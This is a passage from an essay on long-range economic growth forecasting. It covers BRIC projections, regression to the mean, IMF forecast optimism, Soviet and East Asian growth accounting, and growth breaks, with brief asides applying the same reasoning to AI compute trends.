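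Investors who relied on the projections did badly even while the projected direction was right. BRIC shares beat the S&P 500 by 390 percentage points between November 2001 and September 2010, according to Treasury & Risk (2011), but BRIC funds started only in late 2005 or after, when much of that gain was already over. By 2021 an early investor in Templeton's BRIC fund had made about 130%, against 440% for the S&P 500, and Goldman Sachs had closed its own fund, The Business Standard reports. Daly and Gedminas explain that investors earn extra returns from unexpected changes, not from growth that everyone already expects.

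### When China's economy passes that of the United States

The 2003 paper's summary projects that China will overtake the United States by 2039, but its tables and another passage give 2041. According to The Moscow Times (2012), the 2011 update moved the date to 2026 and projected that the BRICs together would pass the United States in 2015. In 2021, Bloomberg Economics expected China to overtake the United States by the mid-2030s. Daly and Gedminas projected that it would happen around 2035.

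A short calculation shows why the date moves so much. Suppose the Chinese economy has size C and grows at rate a, and the American one has size U and grows at rate b, both in dollars and with continuous compounding. They are equal after a time t when

C·e^(at) = U·e^(bt)

and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(U/C) / (a − b)

The time until the smaller economy catches up is the log of the size ratio divided by the growth gap. The growth rates here are for GDP in dollars, adjusted for US inflation, so they include any real appreciation of the yuan.

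In the 2003 tables, China's economy was 12% the size of the American one, so ln(U/C) was about 2.1. Reaching parity in 38 years required U/C to shrink by an average of 5.5% a year. By 2010 China had reached 41%, and parity in 2026 required a rate of 5.6%. The bank therefore brought the date forward by 15 years while assuming almost the same rate, because China was much closer. The 2022 revision moved the date back by nearly a decade, even though China had reached almost 80% of American GDP, because the projected rate had fallen to about 1.8% a year.

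As China gets closer to parity, the growth gap in the formula shrinks, and dividing by a smaller gap magnifies any error in it. The table gives the years to parity for a constant gap, starting from the 2022 ratio of about 80% and from the 2025 ratio of 64%.

| Growth gap | From 80% | From 64% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points a year | 4 | 9 |
| 3 points a year | 7 | 15 |
| 2 points a year | 11 | 22 |
| 1 point a year | 22 | 45 |

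The IMF's appendix alone supports a wide range of dates for China's GDP to match that of the United States. China grew 2.9 percentage points faster than the United States in 2025, and the IMF expects the gap to be 2.1 points in 2026 and 1.5 in 2031. If the real exchange rate doesn't change, China would catch up in about 2041 with a constant gap of 2.9 points, 2046 with 2.1 points, or 2055 with 1.5 points.

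The starting ratio of China's GDP to America's matters too. If China grows two percentage points faster a year, a one-off 10% fall in the yuan delays parity by about five years. Between 2022 and 2025 the ratio fell by more than 10%, from almost 80% to 64%, even though China's real growth exceeded America's by more than two points in each of the last three years. It fell because prices rose much faster in the United States and the dollar stayed strong. Daly and Gedminas had expected the dollar to weaken somewhat, and gave this as one reason they thought China would still overtake the United States.

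Their growth projections alone no longer have China's GDP overtaking America's. They put annual growth at 4.0% in China and 1.9% in the United States for 2024–29, 2.5% and 1.7% in the 2030s, and 1.6% and 1.5% in the 2040s. In the 2050s the American economy is projected to grow faster. Starting from 64% of American GDP in 2025, China would reach about three quarters by 2050 and no further at these rates. Parity would also require the yuan to appreciate by roughly a third in real terms.

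The same formula gives the time an AI trend needs to reach a threshold, with the trend's growth rate in the denominator. Because that rate is so high, the date is fairly steady. If growth stays exponential, a tenfold rise in the time horizon takes 12 to 18 months across METR's confidence interval for recent models. China's date, by comparison, moved 15 years earlier in the 2011 update and about nine years later in the 2022 one.

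All these dates are based on GDP at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, China's economy passed that of the United States in the 2010s and was about a third larger in 2025.

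## Why exceptional growth tends to fall back toward the average

The errors in Goldman Sachs's 2011 and 2022 revisions suggest that the bank's economists underestimated regression to the mean, the tendency of exceptional results to be followed by results closer to the average. Francis Galton described it in 1886, when he found that the children of tall parents are usually shorter than their parents. Very tall people owe part of their height to luck, which their children don't inherit.

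### How much growth carries over

Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, measured how strongly countries' economic growth tends to fall back toward the average. They calculated growth in real GDP per head for up to 142 countries in each decade from the 1950s, and compared each country's growth in one decade with its growth in the next. "Asiaphoria" is their word for the belief that China and India would keep driving the world economy.

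The correlation between countries' growth in neighbouring decades was 0.24 to 0.36, where 1 means that last decade's growth predicts this decade's perfectly and 0 means that it doesn't help at all. It was lowest for the most recent pair, the 1990s and 2000s. Past growth accounted for only 6% to 13% of the differences in growth between countries (the R-squared, or squared correlation). With one decade in between, the correlations averaged about 0.2. With two decades in between, they were 0.15 and −0.02.

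Growth rates across countries have a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so a forecaster who guesses the world average for every country will typically be wrong by about two points. A forecaster who makes the best possible use of each country's growth over the last decade will typically be wrong by about 1.9 points.

This is odd if good institutions, education or geography make countries grow fast, because those things change slowly. Pritchett and Summers had found with two colleagues in 1993 that the usual explanatory variables had a persistence of 0.6 to 0.8, far higher than that of growth itself. They concluded that a country's stable features mostly determine how rich it is and have much less to do with how fast it grows over a decade or two. Rapid growth has to come from something that changes, such as export prices or new opportunities, and those changes can reverse.

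### Shrinking a forecast toward the average

The persistence coefficient is the share of a country's above-average or below-average growth that carries over to the next period. Pritchett and Summers estimated it by regressing each decade's growth on the previous decade's, and got 0.2 to 0.4, or roughly 0.3. Leaving other information aside, the best forecast is then

forecast = average + 0.3 × (past growth − average)

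If the average country grows at 2% a year and China has been growing at 9.74%, China is 7.74 points above average. With a coefficient of about 0.3, roughly 2.3 of those points should carry over, which gives a forecast of 4.3%. A coefficient of 1 would extrapolate China's growth in full, and 0 would ignore its record. For a country already growing at 2%, all three coefficients give the same forecast, which is why Pritchett and Summers think the long, steady growth of countries like Denmark has misled people about extrapolation.

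A simple model explains the coefficient of 0.3 by treating a country's growth in any decade as the sum of a lasting part and a temporary part that doesn't carry over to the next decade. The coefficient is then the share of the variance between countries that comes from the lasting part. With an overall standard deviation of two points, a share of 0.3 means that countries' lasting growth rates have a standard deviation of only about 1.1 points. Most of the gap between an exceptional performer and an average one is temporary, so a forecaster should expect most of it to disappear. Even this model overstates how much growth persists, because growth rates are less strongly correlated between distant decades than between neighbouring ones, and the model predicts the same correlation for both.

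The coefficient describes an average across countries. Most will grow at a rate between their past rate and the world average, and some will fall outside that range. The coefficient is easy to misread as a probability. Ho and Mauro (2015) wrote in *Prognosis*, an article for general readers in the IMF's magazine, that a country has a 30% chance of continuing at its past rate and a 70% chance of reverting to the world average. Those odds would give the right average forecast, but the regression does not describe countries as doing one or the other.

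Pritchett and Summers proposed that forecasters start from the average growth rate and ask why a country should stay above it. Forecasters usually assume that growth will continue and ask for a reason to expect a slowdown. Pritchett and Summers expected China and India to slow mainly because "that is what rapid growth does", and they admitted they were much surer of the slowdown than of its cause or date.

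### China and India from 2013 to 2023

*Asiaphoria Meet Regression to the Mean*, the conference version dated 6 November 2013, also includes numerical forecasts. The first decade they covered is over.

For their main ten-year forecast, they added each country's income level to the regression so that it could predict somewhat faster growth in poorer countries. The table compares this forecast with two alternatives: a continuation of the 2000–10 growth rate, and the 7% that more cautious observers of China expected. The actual figures are World Bank data on real GDP per head, taken from *Constant GDP per capita for China* and *Constant GDP per capita for India* in FRED, the online database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

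| Growth of GDP per head, 2013–23, % a year | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–10 rate continued | 9.74 | 6.01 |
| Softened consensus | 7.00 | – |
| Regression with income level | 5.01 | 4.24 |
| Actual | 5.66 | 4.96 |

The regression came closest for both countries. For China it was 0.65 points too low, while the softened consensus was 1.3 points too high and straight extrapolation 4.1 points too high. By 2023 the average Chinese income was 6% above the level the regression implied and 32% below the level extrapolation implied. The errors were closer together for India, where the regression missed by 0.7 points and extrapolation by 1.05.

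The ranking of the forecasts depends on the pandemic. Between 2013 and 2019, China's GDP per head grew 6.2% a year, closer to 7% than to 5%, and India's grew 5.6%, closer to its old rate than to the one the regression predicted. In 2020 India's GDP per head fell by 6.7%. A forecast shrunk toward the average growth rate of past decades makes some allowance for such shocks, because that average already includes wars, debt crises and recessions. A forecast that continues a good decade makes no allowance for them, so the extrapolators' miss was not only bad luck.

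The choice of regression also affects the forecasts. Without the income level, the regression for the 2000s gives growth of about 4.3% for China and 3.5% for India. The China figure misses actual growth by as much as the 7% consensus did, and the India figure is less accurate than extrapolation. Pritchett and Summers also let persistence vary with the size of the economy, because many people believed that continental economies grow more steadily. In a sample without China and India, they found that large countries' growth persisted less, which put China at around 3% and India at 3% to 3.7%. These were their least accurate forecasts, and all their versions were too low for both countries.

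Their twenty-year forecast for China also looks too low now. They predicted growth of 3.9% a year from 2013 to 2033. Growth averaged 5.66% in the first decade, so it would have to average only about 2.1% in the second for the forecast to come true. In 2024 it was 5.1%.

In October 2013, the IMF forecast that growth per head in 2014–18 would average 6.47% a year in China and 5.14% in India. Pritchett and Summers thought the IMF had assumed far too much persistence for China, and noted that it had allowed for almost no slowdown in India. China then grew at 6.36%, close to the forecast, and India at 6.12%, about a point above it. Over those five years, the IMF's forecasts were more accurate than the statistical rule that exceptional growth falls back toward the average. Growth fell back only in the second half of the decade, when it averaged 5.0% in China and 3.8% in India.

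### Optimism in official forecasts

Two countries are a very small sample, and everybody was already watching these two. Across 185 countries, Pritchett and Summers found that the IMF's growth forecasts for 2014–18 were 0.48 points higher for each extra point of growth in the previous decade. In the historical data they used for comparison, actual growth was only 0.26 points higher. The forecasters allowed for some regression to the mean, but only about two thirds as much as had occurred in the past.

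Ho and Mauro (2016), in *Growth—Now and Forever?*, looked at longer forecasts for poorer countries. IMF and World Bank staff regularly prepare twenty-year growth projections to judge whether a government can carry its debt. Ho and Mauro collected 308 of these, for 70 low-income countries, and compared them with a regression fitted to growth around the world between 1950 and 2010:

growth per head in the next decade = 1.26% + 0.31 × growth in the last decade

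This equation predicts 2.0% growth for a country that had grown at 2.4%, the sample average. The typical staff forecast was 3.1%.

The line through the staff forecasts had a slope of 0.37, only slightly steeper than the regression's 0.31, but its intercept was 2.2% instead of 1.26%. The staff forecasts were therefore 0.9 points above the regression line for a country that had not grown at all, and 1.3 points above it for one that had grown at 6%. Most of the gap was optimism about all countries, and only a small part came from extrapolating success. The staff expected countries to recover after a bad decade and then outperform. Ho and Mauro warn against separating general optimism from extrapolation too precisely, because many different teams made the forecasts.

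The 1.1-point gap is between two forecasts, and when Ho and Mauro wrote, it was too early to know which was right. To compare forecasts with outcomes, they used the IMF's forecasts for 188 countries up to five years ahead. The median forecast was 0.34 points too high at five years, and the errors mostly grew with the horizon. The regression's median error was −0.08, but the comparison gives the regression an advantage because its coefficients were estimated on data that included most of the years being forecast. A method with a median error near zero errs about equally often in both directions, so it could still be badly wrong about most countries.

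Private forecasters show the same tendency. *The Growth Forecast Puzzle* (Kose, Ohnsorge and Sugawara, 2019) used Consensus Economics surveys of professional forecasters, covering 38 economies that make up about 90% of world GDP. Forecasts of global growth made a decade in advance were too high for every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010, by 1.2 percentage points on average. Three-year forecasts were too high by 0.7 points.

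Those eleven years don't amount to eleven separate tests, because a single financial crisis and its aftermath affected most of them. It is more informative that the forecasts followed recent growth up and down, as Goldman Sachs's did. Between 1998 and 2007, as the world economy did well, the average long-term forecast rose from 3% to 3.4%. After the crisis, forecasters cut it year after year. Forecasts can also be too low. In 1998, forecasters expected China to grow 7.5% a year over the following decade, but it grew over 10% a year in the 2000s.

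Ho and Mauro think forecasters' incentives explain much of this. If a country has grown fast and its institutions and schools haven't changed, an economist who predicts a slowdown has no cause to point to. If a country has just had a civil war, its forecaster is unlikely to assume another, although some countries do have one. Almost no published forecast averages over futures with and without a crisis. Governments also promise reforms, and forecasters tend to assume they will carry them out. Forecasts made shortly before a country entered an IMF lending programme were about half a point more optimistic than others, partly because some governments did not carry out the policies they had agreed to.

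### Booms, slumps and the question of which average

Pritchett and Summers found one qualification, that above-average growth persists more than below-average growth. Leaving out China and India, they estimated persistence at 0.44 for countries growing faster than average and 0.07 for those growing slower. A forecast using 0.44 would have put 2013–23 growth at about 5% for China and 3.8% for India. If the average country grew at 2%, China actually kept 0.47 of its above-average growth, close to the 0.44 estimate, and India kept 0.74, well above it.

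A more serious objection concerns the average itself. Since a country's own past gets 0.3 of the weight and the average gets 0.7, the choice of countries to average matters a great deal. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021), like Daly and Gedminas, dates the start of convergence to the mid-1990s. In its data, the average middle-income country's growth rose from 0.6% a year in the 1980s to 4.7% in the 2000s, while the average rich country's fell from 2.0% to 1.8%. The share of low-income countries whose income fell over the decade dropped from 42% in the 1980s to 16% in the 2000s. The paper confirms that growth generally doesn't persist much, but finds that it now persists most in middle-income countries.

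On this view, someone forecasting for China in 2013 should have shrunk its growth rate toward its peers' average of 4.7%. That gives 6.2% for China and 5.1% for India, both closer to actual growth than Pritchett and Summers's main forecasts. But the average for middle-income countries came from an exceptional decade and also regressed to the mean, falling to 2.8% in the 2010s. A 4.7% forecast for the whole group would have been too optimistic for most of it.

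Researchers also disagree about how much catching up took place. Patel and colleagues estimated that, at the pace since 2000, the average developing country would need about 170 years to close half the gap to its long-run income level. They attributed the turn toward convergence mainly to faster growth in poor countries. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) found the same turn but attributed it partly to slower growth in rich countries as well. *Convergence from Above* (Imam, 2026) estimated the income that each country's investment, population and education would support, and found that countries above that level tended to grow slowly afterwards. It estimated that about a third of the convergence between 1960 and 2019 came from countries near the top falling back.

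Since then, catching up has stalled in many developing economies, especially outside China and India, in what amounts to nearly a lost decade, according to the June edition of the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported from the same edition that nearly half of developing economies have failed to narrow the income gap since 2019. In January, the World Bank (2026) had found that about one in four was poorer per head at the end of 2025 than in 2019. Pritchett and Summers had called the convergence effect in their latest regressions unusually large by historical standards. That effect added about 1.5 percentage points to their growth forecast for China and 2 to their forecast for India.

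### One country against the base rate

China is the obvious counterexample. By 2010 it had been growing at more than 6% a year per head for 33 years, whereas booms of that strength had a median length of nine years and usually ended abruptly. Paul Hubbard, an economist on leave from the Australian Treasury, objected in the East Asia Forum that a 1970s forecast based on mean reversion would have completely missed China's take-off. A regression on past growth doesn't account for a government having just allowed private enterprise and opened the country to foreign trade. Hubbard added that China still had a lot of technology left to copy, and predicted that its growth wouldn't settle at 2% to 3% any time soon, which has been correct so far.

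We can check his point for each decade with the FRED series. The table uses the simple rule above, with an average of 2% and a coefficient of 0.3.

| China, growth of GDP per head, % a year | Previous decade continued | Shrunk toward 2% | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–90 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| 1990–2000 | 7.7 | 3.7 | 9.3 |
| 2000–10 | 9.3 | 4.2 | 9.9 |
| 2010–20 | 9.9 | 4.4 | 6.3 |

Extrapolation beat the shrunken forecast in each of the first three decades and lost in the fourth. Its average error over the four decades was 2.3 points, half that of the shrunken forecast. Someone who always used the shrunken forecast would have wrongly predicted an end to the boom for thirty years.

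This doesn't refute the rule, because China is on the list only because it grew so fast. Nobody in 1980 could have picked it out by its growth record, and the rule is only supposed to reduce the average error across all the countries one might have picked. For Brazil and Russia in 2010, it would have done much better than the bank's projections. But China's growth does show that the rule is less useful to someone who cares about a single case, has good reasons to think it unusual, and can't average over 142 others.

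Pritchett and Summers compare their method to predicting the health of a 60-year-old woman, where records of other 60-year-olds are a better guide than her own medical history. That works because there are many 60-year-olds and they are alike in the ways that matter. Growth forecasters have far fewer cases. From 142 countries, Pritchett and Summers could estimate the persistence coefficient for the latest pair of decades to within about 0.14 either way. With ten countries that differed as much as these do, the margin would be around 0.6, and an estimate of 0.3 would be compatible with no persistence or with nearly complete extrapolation. Their sample also excludes every successor state of the Soviet Union, because they required at least 25 years of data, so the base rate that one might apply to Russia includes no data from Russia.

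Training compute for leading AI models is a single trend, so a forecaster who wants to shrink its projected growth toward an average must first choose which other technologies to average. If the coefficient on AI's past growth were around 0.3, that choice would affect the forecast more than AI's own record would.

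## Growth that comes from adding inputs

Regression to the mean implies that exceptional growth usually fades, but it gives no reason to expect a slowdown in one country sooner than in another. Growth accounting sometimes gives one. Economists use it to split a country's past growth into parts and ask how long each part can continue. They applied it to the Soviet Union during the Cold War and to four fast-growing East Asian economies in the 1990s, and the results looked very similar. The Soviet Union then stagnated, while the four East Asian economies became rich.

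### Splitting growth into inputs and productivity

Goldman Sachs used the production function to project GDP from assumed labour, capital and TFP. Growth accounting uses the same function to estimate past TFP growth from measured growth in output, labour and capital. An economist subtracts a third of capital growth and two thirds of labour growth from output growth, and counts the remainder as TFP growth.

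*The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (Krugman 1994) compares a man digging a ditch with a bulldozer to a man digging with a shovel. The first digs faster only because he has more capital, so growth accounting attributes the difference to capital rather than to total factor productivity (TFP). TFP growth is what remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labor from output growth, so it also absorbs every measurement error. If a government overstates its investment growth, estimated capital growth will be too high and estimated TFP growth too low.

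The subtraction understates how much growth depends on TFP. In the Goldman Sachs model, output per worker in rich countries grew 2% a year, with 1.3 points credited to TFP and the rest to capital. But if TFP stopped rising, each extra machine would add less output than the last, and investment would eventually only replace worn-out machines. In the long run, then, all of the 2% depends on TFP. Dividing TFP growth by labour's share of income, two thirds, gives the rate at which output per worker can keep growing without the country investing a larger share of its output.

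### What a higher investment share can do

In Krugman's example, each worker has $10,000 of equipment and produces $10,000 a year, and capital earns a 40% return. If the country invests 20% of its output, each worker gets another $2,000 of equipment in the first year, which adds $800 of output, or 8%. By the time equipment per worker has doubled, output per worker is at most $14,000, and 20% of that buys $2,800 of equipment. Growth is then 6% if the return has fallen to 30%, or 5% if it has fallen to 25%, even though the country still invests 20% of its output.

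The country could respond by investing a larger share. Consider one with a constant workforce, where output per worker grows 2% a year, 4% of the capital stock wears out each year and investment is 20% of GDP. Its capital stock settles at 3.3 years of output. If it doubles its investment share to 40% and keeps it there, the production function with a one-third weight on capital gives this path:

| Years after the increase | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
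|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, % a year | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

When a country doubles its investment share in this model, growth doubles at first and then drifts back toward 2%. Long-run output is proportional to the square root of the investment share, so the country ends up 41% richer than it would have been, with no further gain after that. Even raising the share from 20% to 100%, which would leave nothing to consume, would only multiply output by 2.24, about as much as 41 years of ordinary 2% growth.

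To hold growth at 4%, the country would have to raise its investment share by 4% every year. A share that started at 40% would reach 100% after 23 years.

### Soviet output in American textbooks

The 1961 edition of Paul Samuelson's best-selling economics textbook put Soviet output at about half the American level and growing faster. Samuelson expected it to overtake American output between 1984 and 1997 (Marginal Revolution, *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks*, 2010). The graph in the 1970 edition again started with Soviet output at half the American level (Cafe Hayek, *Growing Fast and Getting Nowhere*, 2006), and by 1980 the projected dates had moved to between 2002 and 2012. Campbell McConnell's rival textbook showed the Soviet economy growing faster than the American one through at least ten editions, but in 1990 still put it at half the size. *Soviet growth and American textbooks*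 (Levy and Peart, 2011) found this pattern across the textbooks of 1960 to 1980 and attributed it partly to the assumption that the Soviet economy used its resources efficiently.

By the formula used for China's overtaking date, an economy half the size of another must grow 2.9 percentage points a year faster to catch up by 1984, or 1.9 points faster to catch up by 1997. Even at the slower rate, Soviet output would have reached 73% of the American level by 1980. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018) collects the CIA's estimates of this ratio, which were 48% in 1961 and 51% in 1969. In a later series, the ratio fell from 58% in 1975 to 55% in the early 1980s. Samuelson could have checked his forecast against the ratio at each new edition.

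Specialists had noticed the Soviet slowdown by the mid-1960s. In January 1964 the CIA reported that Soviet growth had dropped below 2.5% in 1962 and 1963, partly because of bad harvests, and in 1966 the Harvard economist Abram Bergson called the slowdown a "very familiar fact". Krugman writes that economists had predicted it from growth accounts long before it was obvious. They seem to have expected some slowdown, but the accounts didn't show when it would come, and one of these economists wrote in 1966 that its suddenness, "like a horse going lame", had surprised many.

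### Why Soviet growth slowed

*The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen, 2001) reproduces a standard growth account for the Soviet Union. All figures are in percent per year, and total inputs also include land.

| | 1950–60 | 1960–70 | 1970–75 | 1975–80 | 1980–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 5.7 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Labour | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Capital | 9.5 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
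| Total inputs | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| TFP | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

In the 1950s Soviet capital grew 9.5% a year and output 5.7%. To keep capital growing faster than output, a country has to invest an ever larger share of its output. The Soviet share was 22% in 1950, and at those growth rates it would have had to reach about 45% by 1970 and 87% by 1989. It reached only 35% in 1989. Anyone with the figures for the 1950s could have worked out that capital growth had to slow.

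But slower input growth accounts for only 1.5 percentage points of the fall in output growth between the 1950s and the early 1980s, and slower TFP growth accounts for the other two or so. Economists disagree about what happened to TFP.

Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, argued that TFP growth had not fallen at all. In their view the standard account goes wrong by assuming that capital can replace labour fairly easily. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 in the Cobb–Douglas function. Easterly and Fischer estimated it at about 0.4 for the Soviet Union, close to what Martin Weitzman had found in 1970. The production function then becomes

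Y = A · (h·K^(−p) + (1 − h)·L^(−p))^(−1/p)

where the elasticity is 1/(1 + p) and Weitzman's estimates were h = 0.639 and p = 1.48. If capital and labour both start at 1, adding 1% to the capital stock raises output by 0.64%. Once capital per worker has doubled, the same 1% adds 0.39%, and once it has quadrupled, 0.19%. However much capital the country adds, output per worker can never reach more than about twice its starting level. The Cobb–Douglas function has no such ceiling, because there an extra 1% of capital always adds a third of a percent.

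When Allen put actual Soviet investment rates into this function, the GDP per head it gave for 1989 was within 10% of the actual figure. That is a good fit for such a simple model, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found an error in Easterly and Fischer's equation, which made the level of technology jump at the start of each decade. In the corrected estimates, given in Saul (2017), *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, the elasticity rises to 0.75, with a much larger margin of error, and technical progress falls from 2.9% a year in the 1950s to −0.1% in the 1980s. Easterly and Fischer accepted the criticism in their *Reply to Brendan Beare* (2008) but still found a low elasticity with a modified model. Saul estimated the elasticity at 0.37 to 0.40 with most versions of the CIA's data and at 0.69 after replacing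 its output and labour series. Four decades of smooth data from one country are not enough to tell whether returns to capital fell or technology stalled.

Allen attributes part of the slowdown to technology, because the arms race with the United States moved researchers from civilian to military work. He rejects the idea that Soviet growth slowed because capital could not easily replace labour, and thinks wasted investment only made it look that way. Japan raised its investment share from 17% to 38% between 1950 and 1989, more than the Soviet Union did, and ended with two and a half times the Soviet income per head. Between 1975 and 1985 the Soviet coal industry increased its capital stock by 62% and its workforce by a quarter, mostly to reach more remote deposits, but its output rose by only 4%. Planners also spent heavily on refitting old factories when they should have closed them. The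 supply of underemployed farm workers had run out, and the share of unfilled jobs on the first shift rose from 1% in 1960 to 12% in 1985.

Kukić (2024), in *Technical change and the postwar slowdown in Soviet economic growth*, also traces the problem to capital, particularly buildings, and suggests that labour shortages and bad planning left many unfinished and idle. This is compatible with Allen and with a low elasticity of substitution, since a factory without workers is an extreme case of capital that can't replace labour.

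### The dispute over the Asian Tigers

Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, the "Four Tigers", grew by more than 6% a year per head for thirty years. *Growth in East Asia* (Sarel, 1995) reports that the average South Korean in 1990 was 638% richer than their parents had been in 1960, compared with 72% for the average person outside Asia.

Krugman argued that this growth had the same source as the Soviet Union's. In Singapore, the employed share of the population rose from 27% to 51% between 1966 and 1990, and investment rose from 11% of output to more than 40%. In 1966 more than half of workers had no formal education, and by 1990 two thirds had completed secondary school. None of these changes can be repeated. Krugman concluded that Singapore had grown purely by mobilising resources and would not match its past growth rates.

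His evidence came largely from the economist Alwyn Young, whose *A Tale of Two Cities* (1992) compared Singapore with Hong Kong. In the 1970s and 1980s, TFP accounted for over two thirds of the growth in Hong Kong's GDP per head and almost none of Singapore's. Singapore's investment share rose from 9% to 43% between 1960 and 1984 while Hong Kong's stayed near 20% (Marginal Revolution, *What happened to Alywn Young's Hong Kong vs. Singapore contrast?*, 2012). Yet the two grew at similar rates.

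*The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young 1995) extended the accounts to all four economies for roughly 1966 to 1990. The last column of the table shows Young's TFP figures divided by two thirds, which gives the growth in output per worker that each economy could have sustained once its investment share stopped rising.

| | TFP growth, % a year | Sustainable growth per worker, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 2.3 | 3.5 |
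| Taiwan | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| South Korea | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Singapore | 0.2 | 0.3 |

By these figures, growth in all four had to fall by about half or more. Growth did fall in all four, and in South Korea it went from more than 8% a year in Young's period to a little over 3% in the 2010s. But none of them stagnated as the Soviet Union did. South Korea and Taiwan now have incomes per head close to Japan's, and Singapore's is above that of the United States.

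Singapore's figure is the hardest to reconcile with what came later, since its real income per head has more than doubled since 1990. One possible explanation is that Young's estimate was too low. The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh tested this in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?* (2002) with a second way of measuring TFP. Everything an economy produces ends up as income to capital or labour, so TFP growth should also equal

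1/3 × growth of the return on capital + 2/3 × growth of wages

If wages rise and the return on capital holds steady, the economy must be getting more out of its inputs. Hsieh's estimates of this gain roughly matched Young's for South Korea and Hong Kong, but were about one percentage point a year higher for Taiwan and more than two points higher for Singapore. Singapore's national accounts show capital growing so fast that its return should have fallen steeply, but the returns Hsieh observed stayed about constant. Either the accounts overstate investment or those returns were not typical. *Does Singapore Invest Too Much?*, a letter from the San Francisco Fed, could not rule out that Singapore got back less from its investment than it put in.

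Krugman expected East Asia to grow more slowly than before, but still faster than the West for at least a decade, and he was right. Yasuba (2001), in *Beyond Krugman's Myth of Asia's Miracle*, took him to mean that the Tigers would be unable to catch up with the West. Krugman's comparison with the Soviet Union misled readers. Soviet total factor productivity (TFP) grew 1.5% to 1.6% a year in the 1950s and 1960s, almost the same as South Korea's 1.7%, so the growth accounts of the two booms looked nearly identical. The outcomes differed because Soviet TFP then stopped growing, which a forecaster could not have predicted from the earlier accounts.

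### Asking which factors have a ceiling

The useful part of the method applies to any trend that is a product of several factors, because the factors' growth rates add up to the growth rate of the whole, though only approximately when growth is fast. A forecaster can check whether each factor is a share of something, since a share cannot exceed 100%. Singapore's employed share of the population grew 2.7% a year, and at that pace the whole population would have been working by about 2015. Its investment share grew about 5.5% a year and would have passed 100% in 2007. A forecaster can split the growth of AI training compute in the same way, with spending as the factor to watch.

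A ceiling on an input gives only the latest possible date for a slowdown. Soviet growth faded even though investment never got much above a third of output, because the investment yielded so little.

The method can also make a forecaster too pessimistic. Krugman tried it on China in 1994 and found that the answer depended on the starting year. China's efficiency had risen dramatically since 1978, when the government turned toward the market, but measured from 1964 the country looked like another Tiger. He took a middle view, treated part of the gain as a one-time recovery, and called 7% growth more realistic than 10%. China's GDP per head kept growing at more than 9% a year until 2010.

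## Sudden breaks in growth and the width of forecast ranges

Growth accounts can show that a boom will have to slow, but not whether it will fade over decades or stop almost at once. Most long-range projections assume a gradual slowdown. In the Goldman Sachs model, China's growth falls by about a tenth of a percentage point a year from 2005 to 2050. Developing countries have rarely slowed that smoothly. Their growth often jumps to a rate several percentage points higher or lower and stays near it for a decade or more.

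Developing countries also shrink more often than rich ones. Pritchett and Summers reproduce figures from the economic historian Douglass North and two colleagues. In rich countries, GDP per head rose in 84% of years, by 3.9% on average, and fell by an average of 2.3% in the others. Countries with incomes of $2,000 to $5,000 grew by 5.4% in the years they grew, but they shrank in a third of years, by an average of 4.75%. Across all years, rich countries grew by about 2.9% a year and the poorer group by about 1.9%.

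### Brazil after 1980 and Japan after 1991

From 1967 to 1980 Brazil's GDP per head grew 5.2% a year and nearly doubled. From 1980 to 2002 it hardly grew. According to Pritchett and Summers, nobody in 1980 was predicting this, and they suspect standard statistical methods would have rated such a slowdown as extremely improbable.

If the boom had continued, the average Brazilian would have been three times as rich by 2002. A forecaster who shrank the past rate toward a 2% average, with a persistence coefficient of 0.3, would have expected growth of about 3% a year and an income 1.9 times as high. That forecast is much better than extrapolation, but still almost double the actual income.

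Japan's growth slowed in two steps. Its GDP per head grew 9% a year from 1959 to 1970 and then 3.4%. Until the end of the 1980s, many people still believed that Japan would outcompete the rest of the world, and some expected its economy to overtake the American one. In the 20 years after 1991, its GDP per head rose by only 12%, or 0.6% a year. Applying the shrinking rule to the earlier 3.4% rate would have given a forecast rise of about 61%. Japan's TFP doubled between 1961 and 1991 but was 6% lower in 2011 than in 1991.

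Explanations of Japan's growth did not help anyone predict its slowdown. In the late 1980s observers credited the growth to industrial policy, close ties between companies and high investment. Pritchett and Summers write that ten years later the conventional wisdom was nearly the opposite.

### How long very fast growth lasts

To measure how common such breaks are, Pritchett and Summers divide each country's history into growth episodes, using a method that Pritchett had developed with three other economists. A program looks for the years that best split the series for GDP per head into stretches of steady growth, each at least eight years long. It then keeps a country's first break only if growth changes by at least two percentage points. Each later break must be at least one point if growth changes in the same direction as at the previous break, and at least three points if it reverses.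 The United States and France have no breaks by this test, and Argentina has four.

The method finds 28 episodes in which GDP per head grew by more than 6% a year. Seven were still going when the data ended in 2010. Growth slowed after 19 of the 21 that had ended, and sped up after the other two, South Korea's in 1982 and China's in 1991. The median episode lasted nine years, the median drop was 4.65 percentage points, and median growth afterwards was 2.1%, about the world average. The table shows some of the episodes.

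| Country | Episode | Growth during, % a year | Growth after, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 1974–82 | 8.2 | −4.4 |
| Ireland | 1987–2002 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| Greece | 1960–73 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Thailand | 1987–95 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| Taiwan | 1962–94 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Singapore | 1968–80 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| South Korea | 1962–82 | 6.3 | 8.4 |

Growth after a boom varied widely. Incomes shrank in three of the 21 cases and grew by more than 3% a year in eight. Lowering the threshold from 6% to 4% raises the number of episodes to 70 but hardly changes the pattern. The median episode still lasts nine years, and median growth afterwards is 1.85%.

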